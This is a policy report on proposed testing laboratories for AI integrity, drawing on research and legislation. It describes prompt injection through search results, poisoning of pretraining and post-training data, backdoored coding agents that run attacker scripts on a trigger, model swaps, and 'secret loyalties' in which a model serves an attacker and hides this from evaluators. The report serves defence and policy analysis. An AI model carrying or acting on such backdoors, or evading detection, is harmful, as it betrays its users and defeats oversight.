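# Testing facilities for AI security against manipulation, poisoning and compromise

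## What these facilities would test for

Several governments, research institutes and companies have proposed AI security testing facilities, with their own staff, computers and procedures for attacking and examining AI systems under controlled conditions. The staff would test whether an outsider can manipulate an AI system into acting against its users, whether someone planted hidden behaviour in it during training, and whether anyone has tampered with it since.

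The proposals mostly concern large language models, programs that produce text (and increasingly take actions on a computer) by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Ordinary software security helps only partly with these models because their behaviour comes from weights, billions of numbers set automatically during training. A reviewer can read the code of a conventional program, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what it will do in every situation.

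### How developers build a model, and where an attacker can get in

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the public web, and the training program adjusts the model's weights until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get material into that text, although nobody outside the company controls what its filters let through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under web articles by simulating the comments and following them through the usual processing steps. About 3.4% of sampled pages had a comment section, 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives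 a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final collection would have to try somewhat under 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

Planted material has already reached the archives that developers use for training. The audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive and standard source of training text, contained pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in bulk.

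A pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and often reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as working code. Most of this data is private, so an attacker normally needs an insider or a contractor who supplies examples. However, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that anyone with an account can attack a system that learns from users' thumbs-up ratings. They also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text because the companies expect attacks from outside.

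The finished weights are files on servers, so someone who breaks in could replace them with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. To defend against it, they suggest comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the approved version.

At deployment, the developer or a customer adds standing instructions (the system prompt) and connects the model to search engines, files and other software. A system that uses such tools and takes actions over several steps with little human direction is called an agent. An attacker could attack the system through any web page, email or document the agent reads, or through the system prompt, which *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists among the places where an attacker can insert a backdoor without access to training data.

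### Manipulation, poisoning and compromise

Manipulation means steering a finished system through its inputs without changing its weights. In early 2025, a pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, gave Alibaba's chatbot Qwen 2.5-Max an eleven-word request that led its search tool to text the researcher had posted online months before. The technology news site The Stack reported that the chatbot then produced obscene song lyrics it should have refused to write. This attack is called prompt injection. The text contained instructions, and the system followed them as if they came from its user. Obscene lyrics do little damage, but the same method could steer an agent with access to a company's email.

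Data poisoning means planting material in the data that a model learns from or looks up. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent twenty minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their hot-dog eating and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. Despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the page through search, since developers do not retrain their models overnight. The page contained false claims but, unlike the Qwen case, no instructions for the chatbots.

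Compromise is an unauthorised change to a model, its training process, or the software and hardware it runs on. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (sshh12, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the programmer retrained an openly available model over a weekend so that it inserts backdoors into some of the code it writes. The programmer published the model openly as "BadSeek". If someone had secretly installed the same file on a company's servers in place of the approved one, that would have been a model swap.

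These categories overlap at the edges. An employee who poisons a training set inside a company has also compromised the training process.

Poisoning and compromise can both leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated only by a particular input, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters that never occurs in normal use, or something as ordinary as a company's name in a file path. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, so that the developer's tests are less likely to activate the behaviour.

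The tester's degree of access matters when looking for backdoors. In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, and sees a backdoor at work only if an input contains the trigger or something close to it. White-box testing adds access to the weights and the model's internal activity, where a backdoor may leave traces. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box methods inadequate for finding backdoors, but white-box methods can miss them too.

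### Dangerous models and subverted models

People often confuse two questions about a model. The first is whether it could help a malicious user do something like design a pathogen or break into a network. In that case, the model causes harm by doing what the user asks. The second is whether someone has subverted the model, or could, which would make the user the victim.

Whether a model is dangerous and whether it has been subverted are separate questions. A weak model with no dangerous knowledge can carry a backdoor, and a model that could do great harm in the wrong hands may be what its developer meant to build. A company can keep a dangerous model and restrict who uses it, but restricting access does little for the legitimate users of a subverted one. The two questions are confused partly because the same institutions work on both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for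 example, tests models for dangerous capabilities and also contributed to the main poisoning experiment described below.

These facilities would test for subversion. Banerjee and Aarne call the property at stake integrity, which they define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. They borrow the term from information security, where it is used alongside confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping systems running). Manipulation doesn't fit this definition well because it modifies nothing, but it has the same victims, and a laboratory would test for it too.

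### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption poisoning them would require more poisoned text, and the largest models would look safest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned samples or their number, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

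The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they repeated this with half and with double the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model a crude backdoor, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

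The team scored the attack by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they treated an increase of more than 50 as visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

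Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In the Llama runs, the number of poisoned examples was still the main factor in whether the attack worked when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

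The result has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions that Banerjee and Aarne attribute to frontier models, the most advanced ones. Anthropic wrote in its summary that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and the pretrained models never went through realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne are extrapolating when they take the study to suggest that a few samples can poison models of any size. Anthropic adds that getting a chosen document into the training set is harder for a poisoner than producing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

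A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of the gap. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used a complete and clean post-training process to turn each into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

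However, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor activated on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Neither team has shown that a few hundred documents can give a finished commercial model a dependable and harmful backdoor.

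Some evidence points the other way. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Whether size helps the attacker after post-training may depend on the behaviour and on how the attacker plants it. Nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as a frontier model.

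### The DeepSeek R1 case

Advocates of testing often cite one incident as proof that poisoning already happens outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne write that a lone security researcher backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) cites their account and concludes that American companies are "certainly vulnerable" to worse attacks.

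Both versions trace back to a single blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny, the researcher from the Qwen episode, owned the repository, a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules) for more than 25 models. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny and told the model to liberate itself as Pliny had liberated other models. Figueroa and Pliny state that this worked without a live internet connection, and infer that R1 must have learned to do this from the repository during training.

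That could well be right, since developers do scrape public code sites. But the inference rests on a prompt that worked. The post contains no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. It also reports no control, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, so the wording alone may have been enough. The Qwen episode is another reason for caution. Some observers also attributed it to poisoned training data, but it ran through live search, and Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify it as indirect prompt injection. The R1 report is plausible, but it comes from an interested party and is weak support for the claim that someone has already backdoored a leading model on purpose.

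### From sabotage to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne arrange attacks on integrity along a spectrum. Sabotage, at the simple end, makes a model less capable, slower or less reliable, and routine performance tests tend to expose it.

Banerjee and Aarne call the rest of the spectrum subversion, because the altered model serves the attacker. The mildest form is systematic political bias, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. This bias appears across many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking enough questions on sensitive topics, though agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder. Basic backdoors are the next most severe form. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it detects a visual marker and then fails to engage the target. A coding assistant might write subtly flawed software only when it detects a government project. Both systems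 would pass an evaluation that didn't include their trigger.

The most extreme threat is a secret loyalty, in which a model would pursue the attacker's aims across many situations, without a trigger, and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. An attacker might plant one with the same data poisoning that produces a simple backdoor, but the model would have to be more capable of planning on someone else's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet do this but might soon. They doubt that poisoned data scattered across the web is precise enough to instil such a loyalty. An insider with access to post-training would have a better chance. They regard states as the most likely attackers, but also take the threat from company executives seriously, since a chief executive can often override security controls.

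For a laboratory this means that the attacks it could find most easily are also the least worrying ones.

### Security levels

How well a developer must protect a model depends on who might attack it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, created the usual scale, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the resources of the attacker that a developer's defences should withstand. Banerjee and Aarne describe the top three as follows.

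| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people for roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people over several years | Approaching $1 billion |

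SL5 remains a goal, and Banerjee and Aarne say that defences at SL4 and SL5 still need research and development. Even SL5 would not guarantee protection, since the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as protection that could plausibly thwart the most capable states' top-priority operations.

RAND built the scale around the theft of weights and explicitly left integrity out. A company could therefore guard its weights very well and still train on poisoned web pages, because the poison comes in with the rest of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency NIST to add integrity protections at each of the three levels. The scale also matters for testers, because a laboratory that holds a copy of a developer's weights becomes a target for the same attackers.

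### Laboratories, test beds, exercises and certifiers

Four kinds of institution or activity can test for subversion, and they are easy to confuse in a policy proposal. A laboratory is a standing organisation whose staff can design new attacks, keep test material secret, and retest a model when a new version appears.

A software test bed is a set of programs and data for running standard attacks on a model and recording the results. Anyone with the right access, including the developer, can use it, but it does not come with a person to judge whether the chosen attacks were the relevant ones.

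In a red-team exercise, which runs for a limited time, one group (the red team) attacks a system to find its weaknesses, often while another (the blue team) defends it. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure and specialist firms try to poison or sabotage models on isolated replicas of the training systems.

A certification body compares evidence about a product or company with a published standard and decides whether to issue a certificate. It may rely on a laboratory's measurements instead of attacking a model itself, but it cannot begin until a standard exists.

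## The case for a government testing laboratory

The most detailed proposals for a government laboratory come from the United States. Most of them would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST office with a budget of about $10 million a year that evaluates companies' models under voluntary agreements. The office opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the plans to enlarge it all use the name CAISI.

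### Why advocates want one

Advocates argue that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model. It chooses the attacks, when to stop looking and what to publish, and a bad result can delay an expensive product. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger CAISI, arguing that self-reporting and occasional consultation with industry cannot give the government the independent assessments it needs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI with cars, for which federal researchers run crash tests, publish the measurements and set national safety standards. For AI, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check on them.

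The conflict of interest is stronger for subversion than for most other faults. A company has good commercial reasons to find a backdoor planted by a foreign state, but less reason to look for one that its own management ordered. If the concern is a secret loyalty, the chief executive is among the suspects, and no team that reports to the chief executive can settle the question to an outsider's satisfaction. This supports having an outside tester, though not necessarily a government one.

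A government laboratory could also test the AI that government itself uses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out in its 2026 submission to CAISI, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, that federal agencies take in enormous numbers of public comments and contractor documents, any of which could carry a trigger. Agents also run add-ons written by strangers. FDD cites the security firm Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons among the roughly 10,700 it examined on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agents. A benefits office that wants to use an agent can ask the vendor for test results, but it may have nobody who can judge them. Hiring a team of attackers for every agency would be wasteful, and there are probably not enough attackers to staff every team.

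Advocates also want equipment that few organisations outside government have. Some of the tests the Federation of American Scientists envisions use classified material, such as questions about nuclear weapon design. Others need a full copy of a model's weights, so the laboratory's computers would have to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services.

Testers need secret information more for assessing dangerous capabilities than for detecting tampering. Nobody can judge a model's advice on warheads without knowing how warheads work, whereas searching for a backdoor mainly takes access, skill and time. Under a separate plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the laboratory's researchers could do much of their security work without classified information, but would need clearances for jobs like checking whether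 a model leaks particular secrets.

### Four designs

The enlarged CAISI, which the Federation of American Scientists calls CAISI+, would stay inside NIST. It would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for hostile aims such as deception or power-seeking, and fund research into making AI reliable. It would also warn the President in an emergency. Its director could add threat assessments to the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior National Security Council officials.

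The core of the plan's computing would be a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, protected to SL5 and air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). For less sensitive tests, CAISI+ would borrow time on machines at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The core can be small because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the usual rule of thumb for training (six operations per parameter per token), 512 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about six years to repeat that run. They would need little more than a day to train one of the 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. So the core could study how poisoning affects small models, but it could not remove suspect data and retrain a frontier model to see whether a strange behaviour goes away.

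CAISI+'s listed functions mostly concern the harm a model could do and leave out poisoning and backdoors. Its staff, model weights and secure computers would also suit tests for subversion, but somebody would have to add those tests to the mandate.

The National AI Laboratory's mandate would include security work on jailbreaks, backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and models' susceptibility to data poisoning, alongside the science of measuring AI, technical standards and advice on export controls. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which a contractor runs with government money under a long-term agreement, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Commerce Department, as sponsor, would set the goals, and the laboratory would choose its own methods. The Federation of American Scientists suggests either a prototype with a few dozen people or a full laboratory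 comparable to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

Around the beginning of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published a plan for a federal test bed where NIST would test the AI systems that agencies buy to serve the public. Although called a test bed, it would be a laboratory rather than a software platform. Each agency would send in an information packet on the system's purpose, its designer, the source of its training data and the people it affects. A team including engineers, lawyers, economists and anthropologists would then design a test for that system and issue a report card covering the results, the ways the system could malfunction and how to monitor it in use.

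Tailored tests should catch more than a standard battery, but their results are harder to compare between products, and every purchase adds more work. The packet has lost more of its usefulness since 2022, when a vendor could usually say what data its system had learned from. A vendor that now builds a product on another company's frontier model often cannot, and a poisoner would take advantage of that.

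FDD's proposal covers only agents. Federal security tests would include prompt injection, abuse of an agent's tools, poisoned memory (false entries in the notes an agent keeps between tasks) and attacks that spread from one agent to others. Agencies would have to test an agent before first use and again after any significant update. CAISI would work with the Energy Department's laboratories to set up a national testing capability for agencies that lack their own testers. The findings would feed into ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

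| Design | Host | Main work | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | NIST | Dangerous capabilities and hostile aims in frontier models, emergency warnings, research | 80 to 150 technical staff | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| National AI Laboratory, prototype | Contractor, sponsored by the Commerce Department | Part of the full laboratory's work | Dozens | A few tens of millions of dollars a year |
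| National AI Laboratory, full version | Same | Measurement, standards, security flaws including backdoors and poisoning, export controls | About 700 at the comparable institute | About $130 million a year at the comparable institute |
| Test bed for AI that government buys | NIST | Robustness, security and fairness of each system | Mixed team, no number given | No estimate |
| Shared agent-testing capability | CAISI with Energy Department laboratories | Attacks on agents that agencies plan to use | No number given | No estimate |

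The designs differ most in whose systems they would test. CAISI+ and the National AI Laboratory would examine frontier models from companies that may not want to share them. The other two would examine products that an agency is about to buy or use. The agency can make testing a condition of the sale, which makes access much easier to get, but this approach only protects the government's own users.

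### What the Senate bills would create

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would put the facility in the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. In May 2024, he and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.4230). The bill would have created an AI Security Center at the NSA with a research test bed, which company and university researchers could have used at a subsidised price and other federal agencies at cost. Researchers could have worked on companies' private models in a secure environment if the companies agreed. The NSA could have restricted their publications only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

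The bill treated data poisoning as an AI security vulnerability but did not require tests of any particular model. Researchers would have chosen which questions to study at a facility provided by the NSA.

S.4230 never passed. A Senate intelligence bill included the test bed in June 2024, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), but it also lapsed. Congress established the centre in the annual defence act but left out the test bed. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, the centre writes guidance on countering attacks on AI and promotes secure adoption in national security systems and the defence industry. The NSA may close the centre after three years if it first explains why to the congressional intelligence committees. A House intelligence bill from July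 2026 would expand the centre, according to a Republican summary reported by CyberScoop.

Warner's second attempt, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S.5061, goes much further. It would require companies to give the NSA centre access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Companies would also have to register their frontier models with NIST. NIST would report violations of the access rule to the Attorney General, and the company would then have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. If it did neither, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's security guidance.

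S.5061 would also revive the test bed. Companies, agencies and qualified independent experts could use it for security research, including tests of frontier models before release. Critical infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could use it to see what an unreleased model might do to their systems.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, generously describes the result as a "mandatory secure testing environment". The company must hand over the model, and the NSA must share guidance informed by testing, but the bill specifies no test and sets no pass mark. The guidance is voluntary, so a company could ignore it and release the model on schedule.

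The bill's definition of a frontier model might also exclude some subverted models, such as a mediocre coding assistant with a backdoor. It covers only models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The NSA's guidance may deal with threats to a model as well as foreign misuse of it, but the bill does not require the NSA to search for hidden behaviour. The bill also directs the NSA to rely on computing resources from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

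Another part of the bill would instead send secret information to the companies. The NSA would run a pilot programme for at least three years to share intelligence with AI companies that serve federal agencies. The intelligence could cover foreign attempts to sabotage AI systems, including through their training data, and companies could use it only to protect models that the government buys. A developer that knew how a foreign intelligence service poisons training data could search its own data without sharing its weights. However, the programme would not help if the company itself were the suspect.

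Warner introduced S.5061 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors and no action after the introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which looks very unlikely.

### Laboratories that already exist

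Several government-backed laboratories already do some of this work on a smaller scale. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023. Researchers there study how attackers can deceive or corrupt AI systems used in national security. They began with cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence and nuclear non-proliferation. CAISER's first partners were research arms of the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. Oak Ridge also runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, which makes it an obvious candidate for the Energy Department partnership that CAISI+ and FDD's proposal both assume.

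MITRE, which runs several federally funded research centres, opened an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at its Virginia headquarters in March 2024. Its staff use simulations, red-teaming and experiments with human users to look for risks in AI systems that federal agencies plan to use. MITRE has also published a general procedure for identifying what could go wrong with an AI system in a particular use and what evidence would resolve each concern. MITRE's work comes close to what the Institute for Progress asked of NIST, except that agencies do not have to submit their systems for testing.

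The UK government announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.2 million, which it hoped would attract private funding. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security, including through attacks on AI systems. Its partners include AISI, the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. AISI, which has a wider remit, started with £100 million.

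None of these bodies can compel a company to hand over a model. Their public work is mainly research, methods and advice, so it offers little evidence about whether a government laboratory would catch a subverted commercial model.

### Cost

CAISI+ would cost roughly seven to fifteen times CAISI's current budget each year, excluding construction. The Federation of American Scientists argues that spending on this scale is ordinary for national science. The Energy Department typically spends $400–600 million to build a supercomputing facility, and Oak Ridge's computing facility costs $200–300 million a year to run. CAISI+ could also start on borrowed Energy Department machines and build its own core later.

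The chips are probably a small part of the set-up cost. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, including servers, 512 of them would cost between $15 million and $26 million, at most about a sixth of the lowest set-up estimate. The secure building and its protections presumably account for much of the rest. A laboratory that tested only models whose weights anyone can download could do without most of that protection and start far more cheaply, but it would learn nothing directly about the leading American models.

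So far Congress has been willing to spend much less. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than a third of CAISI+'s lowest running cost. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

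The comparisons with supercomputers show that the United States could afford the laboratory, but not that it would be worth the money. That depends on how often its tests would catch something a company's own tests had missed, and neither budgeted plan estimates this.

### Recruitment

Hiring researchers may be harder than securing funding. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers fresh from a doctorate often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, which puts those salaries at roughly $390,000 and nearly $1 million or more. Some researchers also hold shares in private AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. Ordinary federal hiring is also slow.

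The two large plans differ in how they would deal with this. CAISI+ would rely on special hiring powers, the higher federal pay scales for senior scientists and retention bonuses. The National AI Laboratory would employ people through a contractor outside the civil service, which removes the cap, but the salaries would still need funding. The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million, spread over 700 staff, is about $186,000 per person. That is less than the federal cap, and it has to cover chips and all other costs as well as salaries. A National AI Laboratory with the same budget could pay industry salaries only if it employed far fewer people.

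Its backers therefore lean on something other than pay. Many industry researchers cannot publish what they find, and some have taken large pay cuts to move to universities, so a laboratory that let them publish important work might attract them. I'd expect

 this to work better for research on open models than for tests of unreleased ones, because a laboratory that holds companies' secrets and working attacks must keep much of its work private. Both of Warner's bills would let the NSA restrict what researchers publish.

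CAISI's recent history will not help with recruitment either. According to ABC News, the office hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Obernolte's bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. He proposed an amendment to lift that limit but withdrew it too.

### Duplication

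A new laboratory would join several government agencies already involved in testing AI models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce among those involved. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing programme and that its deputy director wants access to "all" models. A developer could end up sharing the same weights with several agencies, giving thieves more places to steal them from, while the agencies compete for the same few experts.

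Backers of the National AI Laboratory propose that CAISI coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory, which would do the large-scale technical work. Federal rules allow a new research centre only where existing ones cannot meet the need, so the backers must also show that existing centres fall short. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Software Engineering Institute works mainly for the Defense Department, and that the cybersecurity centre MITRE runs for NIST deals with security rather than general model evaluation.

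That reply is weakest for tests that look for backdoors and poisoned data, because these are security work, where the new laboratory and MITRE's centre would overlap most. The plan acknowledges that Commerce would have to separate their roles clearly. Expanding the existing centre might also be quicker, since recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up.

The newest federal testing effort focuses mostly on dangerous models rather than subverted ones, so a single government body assigned to test for subversion would duplicate less work than one might expect from the number of agencies involved.

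The choice of host would still matter. The NSA has classified computers, cleared staff and knowledge of foreign attackers, but it also breaks into foreign systems. When American agencies discover a software flaw, an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence use. S.5061 would order a study of whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems. Until someone settles that question, a developer could reasonably fear that a laboratory inside the NSA might find a way to manipulate its model and not tell the developer. NIST has no such conflict, but it has less money and fewer secure facilities.

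NIST's parent department has not kept CAISI clear of politics, though. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the ABC News version of that story fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the President could bring CAISI more money. A government laboratory that cannot publish may still warn ministers and agencies about a subverted model, but everyone else would have to trust its word, much as they now have to trust the companies.

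## The case for attack exercises inside AI companies

A government laboratory would usually receive a model after the developer had finished training it. Some people who worry about tampering think this is too late. They want a red team, with the company's permission, to break into its systems and try to poison its models while defenders try to stop the attack.

### Why test before the model is finished

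A tester who searches a finished model and finds no backdoor can't tell whether the model has none or the search missed one. Banerjee and Aarne also expect attackers to design backdoors to evade whatever detection methods testers use. In an exercise, the red team knows what it planted, so anyone can check afterwards how much of it the defenders caught.

An exercise can also test defences that can't be assessed by examining a model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers phish engineers at an AI company, use that access to study its data filters, and then flood public code repositories with material that the filters will let through. The resulting coding agent writes exploitable bugs only when it detects American software, and the company takes nine months to discover this. Its staff could have stopped the attack before the model existed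 by catching the phishing email or noticing an intruder reading the filter code.

The filters are worth testing separately. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, in which 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to plant a backdoor. If the filters remove 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training text, but if they remove 99%, 29 million are enough. A difference of less than one percentage point in the filters' accuracy changes the amount of poison the attacker needs tenfold, and nobody can determine that accuracy from the finished weights. A red team could measure it by sending known poison through the filters.

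The numbers are uncertain. They are based on the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment (about 420,000 tokens, not 287,000) and depend on the same amount working on a model almost 400 times larger than any that team trained from scratch.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Advocates of these exercises cite a precedent from June 1997, when an NSA red team attacked the Defense Department's own networks. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how NSA director Kenneth Minihan spent a year getting permission. The Pentagon's general counsel doubted that hacking military computers was legal, even as a test. NSA lawyers found a 1990 directive that allowed it with the defense secretary's written consent. The red team could use only equipment and software that anyone could buy.

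The team of 25 prepared for three and a half months, and almost nobody else knew. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the attack, but it was over in four days. On the first day the team broke into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the President's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, or one like "12345". The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate was harder to break into, so a team member got the password by phoning and saying he was from the IT department.

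The red team left a harmless marker on most systems, but on some it altered messages, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. According to Kaplan, only one person in the department responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who noticed something odd and took his server offline. The team also found that real intruders, traceable to French internet addresses, were already inside the network.

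The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, states that the team only simulated its attacks on civilian power and telephone systems, though it based them on known weaknesses. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, adds that the exercise included mock physical attacks, including the hijacking of a ship by participants playing North Korean special forces.

Technical repairs started quickly. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of after-action slides, records that the NSA had already passed on 80% of its vulnerability list and that technical staff were scheduled to visit the affected headquarters between 23 June and 3 July. The Joint Staff also planned to test the fixes in later exercises.

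The organisational response took much longer. When the NSA team presented its results, the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was. In February 1998, two 16-year-olds in California broke into military computers through a well-known software flaw, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings and that the department still could not detect intrusions well enough.

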